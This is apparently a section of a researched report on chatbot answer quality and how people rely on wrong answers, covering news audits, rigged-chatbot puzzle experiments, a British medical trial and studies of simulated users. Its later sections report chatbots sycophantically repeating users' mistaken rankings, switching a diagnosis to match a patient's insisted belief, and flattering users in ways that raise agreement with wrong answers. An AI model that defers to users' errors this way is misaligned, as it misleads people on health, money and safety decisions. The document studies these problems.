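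Graders can be more exact when a profession agrees on what a good answer contains. OpenAI's HealthBench test, which Artificial Analysis also runs, has 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for grading the replies. This reduces the influence of style, because a fluent reply can still lose marks for failing to tell someone who needs hospital care to go to hospital.

### Why one answer is good and the next is bad

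Answer quality varies widely by topic. The EBU found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Chatbots did worst on facts that had changed, detailed figures, and questions that mixed fact with opinion. Many practical questions have these features. For example, tax allowances and benefit rules change, so an answer that was correct last year may now be wrong.

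Web access helps with this less than one might expect. Three of the chatbots named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Relying on a 2006 BBC article, Copilot also told someone who asked about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Laughlin notes that search options are often off by default, and OpenAI told Which? that people researching products should select its search tool.

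Searching may also make chatbots less likely to say they don't know, because a search nearly always turns up something to base an answer on, whether or not it is any good. The EBU cites figures from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, showing that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained live web search. In the EBU's own audit, chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

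A chatbot can accept a false premise in a question, as with the £25,000 Isa, but it can also reject a true one. When broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini twice denied that it had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. In fact, two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. So users can't take either agreement or a correction as proof that the chatbot has checked the facts.

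Missing context causes errors that are harder to notice. Legal rules differ between parts of the United Kingdom, and Laughlin found that the chatbots often failed to take this into account. A tenant in Glasgow who doesn't mention Scotland could get an accurate account of English law. The answer wouldn't look wrong, and checking it against a website about English law would seem to confirm it.

Answer quality also depends on the product and the price. Google's two services gave noticeably different answers to the same questions in the Which? test. AI Overviews did better on law and health, and Gemini on money and consumer rights. Scores for the best models may not apply to what most people use. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reports that consumers in the United States need a subscription costing at least $99.99 a month to use Carbon. Its hallucination rate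 of 11% is therefore a poor guide to the free version of Gemini. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 likewise come from their maximum effort settings, which many users never select.

Some answers vary for no reason that a user could identify, as when two people described nearly the same headache and got opposite advice. Asking each question only once can't show whether a wrong answer comes from this variation or from a lasting weakness in the topic.

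### What a well-formed question hides

These tests mostly use questions that are complete from the start. Jackson and colleagues had their program rewrite questions until each contained everything needed to answer it. The broadcasters typed one finished question into a new chat and graded the first reply. Kumar and colleagues used posts written by people seeking help, but those posts gave enough detail for strangers to respond. Real users leave things out, misjudge which facts matter and ask follow-up questions that may make the answer better or worse. A chatbot that scores 95% on complete questions could do much worse with someone who doesn't think to mention that they are pregnant or that their loan is in joint names.

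The tests also don't show what happens after the reply. Users may spot an error before it does much harm, or misread a correct answer and come to serious harm. The Which? and EBU audits also don't measure what people would have found without a chatbot. If 20% of a chatbot's news answers have a serious inaccuracy, someone might still be better off using it than relying on a half-remembered headline, though worse off than if they had read the article.

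## Experiments with wrong answers: do people notice and check?

To study how people respond to wrong answers, some researchers secretly instruct a chatbot to err, and others pick questions that it gets wrong by itself. In most of these experiments, people followed more than half of the wrong answers. They followed fewer when they had money at stake, learned their results as they went along, or saw doubtful figures marked in red.

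### Reasoning puzzles with a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave adapted their puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a university laboratory. Two-thirds could consult a version of GPT-4o rigged to give some wrong answers, which gave a short explanation with every answer. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, not much less than the 92.7% for right ones.

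The 79.8% figure overstates the harm done by the chatbot's errors, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers cut accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, a drop of 14.3 points, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If the chatbot made no difference to people who didn't consult it, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about 27% of the cases where people did (14.3 ÷ 0.528). In roughly another 53%, people followed its wrong answer on a puzzle they would probably have got wrong alone.

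Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender, accepting an answer with little scrutiny, from cognitive offloading, using a tool to support one's own reasoning, as with a calculator. Across their three experiments, people who asked a chatbot that was wrong followed its answer in 73.2% of cases, which the researchers counted as surrender. In 19.7% of cases, people rejected its answer and solved the puzzle, which counted as offloading. In the other 7.1%, they rejected its answer but gave another wrong one. But the researchers did not observe how much scrutiny anyone applied, so someone who thought hard, arrived at the wrong answer of 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered.

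Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it. They had some reason to be more confident, since they solved about 51% of the puzzles instead of 46%, but their confidence rose by more than their accuracy. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

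### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

Some decisions, such as what to do after missing a train connection, leave little time to question a chatbot. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 people attempted seven puzzles each, six of them with access to a chatbot, and about half of the people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People under the time limit who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

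The researchers had expected time pressure to increase reliance, but people asked the chatbot about as often with the limit (49.9% of puzzles) as without it (53.9%). They also followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3% of the time) as without it (74.6%). But people under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer found the right one less than a third of the time, compared with about three-quarters of the time across all three experiments. This may be partly because they ran out of time.

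The third experiment had 450 participants. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they asked for advice and it was wrong, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of all advice.

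Their accuracy is less encouraging:

| | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Reward and feedback raised accuracy by 14.8 points when the chatbot was wrong and by 21.8 points when people had no chatbot, so much of the improvement probably came from working harder on every puzzle. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 11.7 points in the unrewarded group and by 18.7 points in the rewarded group, because people who were trying harder would have solved more puzzles without it. By the break-even calculation, the chatbot would need to be right about 53% of the time to help the rewarded group, compared with 31% for the unrewarded group. These comparisons are rough, since each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot.

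Shaw and Nave did not test rewards and feedback separately, which makes the result hard to apply to everyday decisions. Someone choosing a mortgage has a strong incentive to get it right but may not learn for years whether the advice was good.

### Who follows wrong answers

People who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the odds of doing so were about 3.5 times as high for people one standard deviation above average in trust (more trusting than about five in six others) as for people of average trust. The odds of following a wrong answer were about three-quarters lower for people who scored one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence, measured with a two-minute reasoning test, than for average scorers.

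Thinking style mattered less consistently. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, asked the chatbot less often and did better on puzzles where it was wrong. But once they had asked, they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. In the second experiment, trust predicted who would follow the chatbot, but intelligence and need for cognition did not. All three were related to surrender in the pooled experiments.

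These correlations have other possible explanations. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it. People who do well on a reasoning test can also solve more of the puzzles themselves, which makes a wrong answer easier to spot. They might not have that advantage with a question about boiler repairs.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

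People can't work out a missing fact the way they can work out a puzzle, so it may be best to admit they don't know it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether access to AI makes people less willing to admit this. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Web pages seldom describe such details, so language models tend to invent them. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, answered that Monica drives a Fiat 500, but she drives a Toyota Aygo.

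In one experiment, people without AI said "I don't know", or gave no real answer, to 44% of the questions. Among people who could ask for the model's answer, the figure was 3%. The other experiments had similar results:

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live answers on request | No | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
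| 1b: recorded answers on request | No | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: advice shown without a request | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them to give up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed.

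The fall in "I don't know" answers is harder to interpret. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was almost always wrong. But the participants did not know that, and the strategy standard depends on how good they could expect the advice to be. When the researchers tried newer models in July 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave acceptable answers to five of the six questions by the researchers' marking key, missing only the one about Monica's car, so someone who relied on either model would mostly have been right.

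People were nevertheless far too confident in the answers they got. In the second experiment, with no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, but people with AI got only 10% of the questions right. Other participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering made financial sense only if their chance of being right was above 50%. Their average confidence with AI was 73.5, so answering must have seemed worthwhile, but they were right only 17% of the time.

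People were more careful when money was at stake. In the third experiment, they asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 when no money was at stake, and they got more answers right. Based on the percentages in the table, people with money at stake would still have lost an average of about 36 cents with AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

In the fourth experiment, the advice appeared beside every question without being requested, much as AI summaries appear above search results. "I don't know" answers became about as rare as when people had to request the advice. An AI's answer can evidently affect people who didn't ask for it. No experiment randomly assigned people to requested or unrequested advice, however, so it is unclear whether either does more harm.

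### Choosing a car with AI search

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested a task closer to ordinary shopping. They asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between pairs of SUVs. The better car in each pair had more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine. Others used an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences but gave no links and could not search the web. The study took place in spring 2023, when developers could not yet easily add those features to such a tool.

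The AI tool cut the average time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. Accuracy on the first four pairs was similar, at 95% with the AI and 92% with ordinary search. People also enjoyed using the AI tool more, rating it 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for ordinary search.

The researchers included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner in the fifth pair. The AI tool tended to give the car's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the figure with the seats folded down. This mistake made the roomier car look like the smaller one. Only 47% of people chose correctly with the AI tool, compared with 93% with ordinary search.

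All 27 people who received the wrong answer chose the wrong car. The other 24 AI users chose correctly because the tool gave them correct figures. Whether it did so depended partly on what they typed. Among people who asked only once, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the whole question, while those who got a right answer had tended to put it in their own words. Eleven people made four or more queries, and all of them got accurate replies. Nobody who received the wrong answer went back to question it, and AI users rated their results as highly for reliability as search users did.

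In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to make errors easier to notice. They gave 120 people a tool built on GPT-3, an older model that let the researchers see the probability it assigned to each number it produced. One group saw no colours, another saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less highlighted in red, and a third also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the question that the tool usually got wrong, 26% of the group without colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

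The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who saw colours and began by asking for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question when the tool was right, and 15 of 31 did so when it was wrong. Without colours, 2 of 19 such people asked one on either question.

The colours were more likely to help in the experiment than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers had secretly supplied the tool with the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the final pair, so red was a good sign of an error and asking again was a good way to correct it. An ordinary chatbot may repeat its mistake, and a model's internal probabilities don't always match how often it is right. Even with this help, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car.

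### Doubting, checking and finding the error

A person can accept a wrong answer without doubting it, doubt it without checking, or check it and still miss the mistake. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate these possibilities in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of 18 studies. They are interested in the chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public. They classified all 18 studies as examining reliance, but only six as examining checking and two as examining scepticism. So researchers often know that people accepted an error, but not at which point they could have caught it.

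A link to a source makes an answer easier to check, but someone who sees no reason to doubt the answer may never click on the link. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. The correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website, but a customer would have needed a reason to look for it.

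Something in a reply, such as a contradiction, can make people doubt it. People can also be suspicious because they know that chatbots are unreliable on some kinds of content, such as numbers or policy terms. That knowledge would be especially useful against a fluent mistake, which has no other warning sign. But none of the 18 studies compared kinds of content, so they can't show whether people question a chatbot more closely about refund rules than about recipes.

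In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) directly recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from GPT-4.1 already on the screen. The chatbot could search the web, but half of the answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to open Google results for the question, and could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

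Most people either checked everything or checked nothing. Eighty-two participants visited at least one website other than an AI tool for each of the six questions, 63 did so for none, and 54 did so for only some. But when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions, so people may believe they check more selectively than they do.

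Participants were also no more likely to visit other websites when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They checked other sites more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but this belief also led them to reject right answers. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

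More surprisingly, people who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. Much of this is probably because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One question was which South American country has the greatest plant diversity after Brazil. The answer is Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, and a Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela higher. Someone who checked could easily have found a page that seemed to confirm the chatbot's answer. Checking is more likely to work when one source can settle the question, such as a bank's own terms for its withdrawal penalties.

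Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall. But they did no better on the questions where they consulted more tools than usual, so their accuracy may come from differences between people rather than from the extra opinions. People who knew terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" did better when the chatbot was wrong. They were no more likely to check, so they may have been better at judging what they read.

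The same experiment tested whether a friendly manner encourages overreliance. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, and others got one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The friendly version roughly doubled people's odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. It did not change how often they checked or how accurate they were overall.

Yazan and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their conclusion that warmth subconsciously increases overreliance. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large as the effect on agreement with wrong answers, and narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may make people agree more whether the chatbot is right or wrong, as acknowledging people's perspective did in Mizrak and colleagues' experiment. The main evidence that the effect was subconscious is that only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth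 when explaining their decisions.

The study may also understate overreliance. The researchers excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, judging that they had made no real effort, but some of them may behave the same way at home. Many others dropped out when asked to install the browser extension, so those who stayed may not be typical users.

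### Do the results apply to everyday decisions?

Nobody's health or savings depended on these answers, and Shaw and Nave acknowledge that their puzzles capture a specific kind of thinking. But people also followed wrong answers about films and cars, so trick puzzles can't fully explain why people follow wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe another experiment, by Liu and colleagues, in which 77 people used a chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies, and some people hesitated but accepted them anyway.

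The experiments on puzzles, films, cars and general knowledge used questions with a single correct answer, so their results may not hold for advice about leaving a job or a partner. People making those decisions know far more about their situation than the chatbot does, which could help them reject bad advice. But they may also want a particular answer, which a sycophantic chatbot might give them.

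These chatbots also erred far more often than people would normally expect, so the experiments can't show how often wrong advice misleads people in ordinary use. They better show how people respond once a wrong answer appears, though people would probably be less careful with a chatbot that is nearly always right. The car experiment fits this, because the AI tool had done well on four pairs before the fifth, where all 27 people who received its wrong answer followed it. But that was one question, and the error was hard to see. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is still unknown whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

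The kind of error also matters, since a less plausible mistake would probably have fooled fewer people than the tempting wrong answers to Shaw and Nave's puzzles did. The errors about films and cars are more realistic because the models made them without being told to.

The stakes were small, but not trivial compared with what participants earned. Marcoccia and colleagues paid a base rate of 30p, and someone who got all six questions wrong stood to lose 60 cents. Even these sums made people consult the AI less and get more answers right. People probably take more care over a large investment or a worrying symptom, but these experiments don't show how much more. Even with rewards and immediate feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants followed more than half of the wrong answers they received when they consulted the AI. Motivation helps only if people can judge the answer themselves or know where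 to check it.

Participants may have trusted the chatbots because researchers supplied them, or assumed that they should use the answers. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have thought their task was to repeat what the tool told them, but reply that random assignment would have spread such people evenly between the two tools. This only partly addresses the problem, because an AI's one-sentence verdict is much easier to repeat than a page of links.

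The experiment with rewards addresses the objection better. Shaw and Nave's rewarded participants had a clear reason to put accuracy ahead of pleasing the researchers, and immediate feedback showed them when they were wrong. They rejected wrong answers twice as often as the other participants, so some of the others' compliance may have come from indifference or a wish to cooperate. But those motives can't explain why the rewarded group still followed most of the wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues' participants could use their own chatbots and any website, yet 28% opened no other source.

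None of these experiments compared a chatbot supplied by researchers with one that participants already used. People might be warier of their usual chatbot if they have caught it making mistakes, but they might check it less than an unfamiliar one if its answers have seemed good for months.

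## Trials with open conversation: what users leave out

People who describe a problem to a chatbot in their own words may not get a good answer because they leave out facts it needs, or they may get one and not use it. The best evidence on both problems comes from the British medical trial that Bean and colleagues published in February 2026.

### A medical trial with 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses, including a cold, gallstones, pneumonia and a bleed around the brain. Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, with some irrelevant facts, so participants had to pick out the ones that mattered. All three doctors agreed on the best of five actions for each scenario: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended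 answers, listed conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which could search the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose an action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

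The researchers also gave the three models the full scenarios and the same two questions, with no user involved:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
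| User chooses the right action | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 of every 100 cases when they worked alone and in about 69 when they talked to a user. Users named one in their final answers in fewer than 35. So in at least 34 of every 100 conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition that the user did not include in the final answer.

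The control group did better at naming conditions. Their odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means they did so in no more than about 48% of answers. They were also more likely to name a serious "red flag" condition. One possible reason is that a page on the NHS website is usually titled with the name of a condition, while a chatbot can give a paragraph of advice without naming one.

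The chatbots did not significantly change what people decided to do. Across all four groups, people chose the right action 43.0% of the time, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Even so, people who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions.

The trial's most striking result, the fall from 95% to below 35%, concerns naming the illness. A patient's outcome depends more on the action they choose, and the models alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time. Someone who gave the chatbot every fact and followed its advice would still have made the wrong choice in more than four cases out of ten. With Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and the people using it was too small to rule out chance.

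In the University of Oxford's announcement of the results, Rebecca Payne, the study's lead doctor, warned that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". People with a chatbot made many poor decisions, but people without one made about as many. The trial is therefore little evidence that asking a chatbot leads to worse decisions than searching the web, though chatbot users did worse on red-flag conditions, which is a concern.

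### What users left out

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, but the other nine never did. One person given the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about a pain without saying where it was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that could have pointed to gallstones.

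The two people who got opposite advice from GPT-4o in the headache scenario had also given it different information. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the one told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly. Bean and colleagues present the pair as an extreme case of a model responding inconsistently to similar messages, but the missing detail was medically important. Telling the other person to lie down in a dark room was still bad advice, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be signs of meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario. The chatbot could have asked how the headache started.

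Doctors don't expect patients to know which details matter, so they ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis. The paper calls the distance between a patient's first description and an orderly medical case the "preformulation gap". Most medical tests of AI skip this stage by using cases that someone has already put in order.

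Asking good questions is a skill separate from medical knowledge, and AI models may be weaker at it. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) had AI models and resident physicians question the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 turns for each. On average, the physicians diagnosed 29 cases and the models 16. The physicians needed about seven turns and the models twelve, so the models presumably asked less useful questions or made less use of the replies. These were hard cases, however, and a simulated patient may answer differently from a real one.

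More information from the user did not always help in the British trial. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, it wrote almost entirely about a single unimportant term, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. One chatbot recommended that a British user call an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line.

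Some of the first loss may also come from how the researchers measured it. They asked the models directly to name relevant conditions, but users could ask whatever they liked. If a user asked only "should I see a doctor?", the model might have given sensible advice without naming a condition, and the researchers would have counted that as a failure to name one.

### Right suggestions that users did not use

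The second loss, between the chatbot's suggestions and the users' final answers, was larger and partly due to underreliance. The chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, and at most about half of those suggestions can have reached the final answer. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions on average.

By contrast, in the experiments with rigged puzzles, people who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right. The form of the advice probably explains much of the difference. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave one answer to each question, and each question had one correct answer. In the medical trial, the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34.0% of which were on the doctors' list, and users had to decide which to keep.

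Users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the chatbots' suggestions. They listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. If they had picked at random from everything the chatbots suggested, about 34% would have been correct. So the same users who dropped correct suggestions also kept wrong ones, which is overreliance by the outcome standard. Advice to trust chatbots more, or to trust them less, would not have helped these users tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

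The trial did not penalize wrong conditions, so users would have scored best by copying down every condition the chatbot mentioned. They would have been marked correct about 69% of the time, twice their actual rate. A real patient gains less from such a list, though an unlikely condition on it can still justify going to hospital if it is dangerous.

Bean and colleagues could trace the two losses only for medical conditions. They did not count how often the chatbots recommended the right action, so it is unknown whether people who chose the wrong action had ignored good advice, followed bad advice or received no clear advice. They also did not collect participants' answers before the conversations, so they could not tell whether someone who correctly wrote "gallstones" had already thought of it.

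The participants may have done better or worse than people who are actually ill would. They had a written description, which made it easy to copy out the relevant facts, and they earned £2.25 whether or not they got the answer right. A person in pain has more reason to take care and can answer questions the written scenario does not cover, such as whether it hurts more after eating. But they may be frightened, and they have to describe their symptoms without a written account to copy from.

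### When users' mistakes come back as advice

Users can also mislead a chatbot by giving it wrong information. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied this with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. In survival tasks, each person ranked items alone by their importance in an imagined emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. The researchers compared all the rankings with those of experts, using a score that gives the most weight to the top places and equals 1 for a perfect match.

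People's first rankings contained an average of 2.21 items that, according to the experts, did not belong there. GPT-4o recommended roughly one more wrong item for every four in the user's first ranking. People who began with worse rankings therefore got worse advice, although they needed good advice most.

GPT-4o's advice was better when it shared more items with the user's ranking, and worse when it repeated a larger share of the user's errors. Repeating all of a user's errors instead of none was associated with a drop of 0.39 in the quality of the advice. This is partly true by definition, since a list that repeats wrong items has less room for right ones. The drop for users' final rankings was only 0.09, so they did not simply copy GPT-4o's advice.

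The results are consistent with GPT-4o picking up errors from the user, but it might have made some of the same mistakes without seeing anyone's ranking, because people and language models may share misconceptions about what helps in an emergency. Koyuturk and colleagues did not report how GPT-4o ranked the items on its own. They also point out that a model may repeat a user's items even if it has no tendency to please, because words already in the conversation become more likely to appear again. Either way, the user may mistake the repetition for independent support.

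The researchers also tested whether a lesson in AI literacy would help. Between the second and third tasks, everyone watched a short video about how language models work and how they tend to agree with users. One group then learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other learned five rules meant to reduce sycophancy, such as leaving personal assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and asking for evidence.

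The lesson on sycophancy made GPT-4o less likely to put a wrong item exactly where the user had, cutting the odds by about three-quarters relative to the other group. But it did not reduce the share of users' errors that GPT-4o repeated somewhere in its advice, or improve people's final rankings. An item moved from second place to fourth, for example, can still be wrong. Since both groups learned about sycophancy from the first video, the comparison can't show whether that basic warning helped.

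When users bring a wrong idea to a medical conversation, it is often a diagnosis. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) rewrote medical test cases in the first person and had a simulated patient insist on a mistaken belief about the cause. Models changed their diagnosis to match this belief, even when the patient blamed an unrelated organ. The cases still contained clinical terms and details that ordinary people would seldom provide, and the study did not test whether a model would return to its first diagnosis once the patient stopped insisting. The same tendency matters when a user asks about a quarrel with a partner, because the chatbot has only one side's account.

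These findings qualify the usual advice to give a chatbot as much context as possible. Facts such as "the pain started suddenly after dinner" help it answer, but a guess such as "I'm sure it's just indigestion" may bias the answer towards that guess. Someone who wants a second opinion does better to describe the symptoms first and mention the guess later, or not at all.

### Requests spread over several messages

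People seldom give all the facts at once. Suppose someone asks how to return a faulty washing machine, then adds that it was second-hand, and two messages later mentions that it came from a private seller. Each fact changes the answer, but a chatbot that first assumed the machine came from a shop may keep answering as if it did.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) measured the effect by taking complete requests from existing tests and having a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. Models scored an average of 90% when they received the whole request at the beginning and 65% when it arrived over several messages, even though they had the same information by the end. The paper's explanation is that models that go wrong early in a conversation do not recover.

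*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem when facts arrive one at a time. Models judging how urgently a patient needed care gave too much weight to the first complaint and too little to what came later. These conversations were also simulated. If real ones go the same way, a patient who opens with "I've been feeling tired" and only later mentions breathlessness could get a less urgent answer than one who mentions both at once.

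The drop may be smaller than 25 points with real people. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users were passive and did not correct the model when it made a wrong assumption. Many people would object if a chatbot kept talking about the shop's returns policy. In the British medical trial, one person with the kidney stone scenario successfully corrected Llama 3 after it misread the symptoms.

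But people can correct only the mistakes they notice. The washing machine's owner can see that the chatbot's answer is about the wrong seller, whereas a patient may not realise that its advice assumes their headache came on slowly.

*Intent Mismatch* attributes the loss to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. In support, it reports that models regained much of the lost accuracy when an added step rewrote the user's messages before the model answered. Users can do something similar when an important fact comes up late, by opening a new chat and putting everything into one message.

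### Why tests without real users did not predict the results

Predicting these failures would be much cheaper for developers than recruiting hundreds of people to find them. Bean and colleagues tried two ways to do this. They first gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams, about the same conditions as in their scenarios. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about an illness while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

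They also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. They gave it the scenario, told it to talk like someone with no medical knowledge, and had it consult one of the three chatbots. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the real participants' rates.

The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did, whereas real people given the same scenario disagreed. Scenarios where choosing an action was hard for simulated patients were only slightly more likely to be hard for people, and there was no relationship for naming conditions. A likely reason is that GPT-4o reads the whole scenario and reply and passes on the facts a medical text would mention, whereas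 a person might skim a long answer or forget to say where the pain is.

Studies of other kinds of task also found that simulated users behave differently from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks in which an AI agent handled a request. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than people did, and simulators built on more capable models were not necessarily more lifelike. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real people and 24 simulators in coding and writing.

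Simulated users can make an AI look better or worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work with an AI agent on shopping tasks. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a developer who relied on them could miss failures that affect some users more than others.

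The results on users' mistaken beliefs and on requests spread over several messages depend heavily on simulated users. They identify faults in models, but it is uncertain how large those faults are in everyday conversations.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The British participants used models from 2024, and today's are far more capable. It is still unclear whether the gap between a model alone and a person using it has narrowed. More medical knowledge can't close much of it, because the models in the trial already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given all the facts. Any large improvement has to come from models that ask better questions or reply more clearly, or from users who make better use of the replies. Bean and colleagues say that newer models might do better with real users or might only widen the gap.

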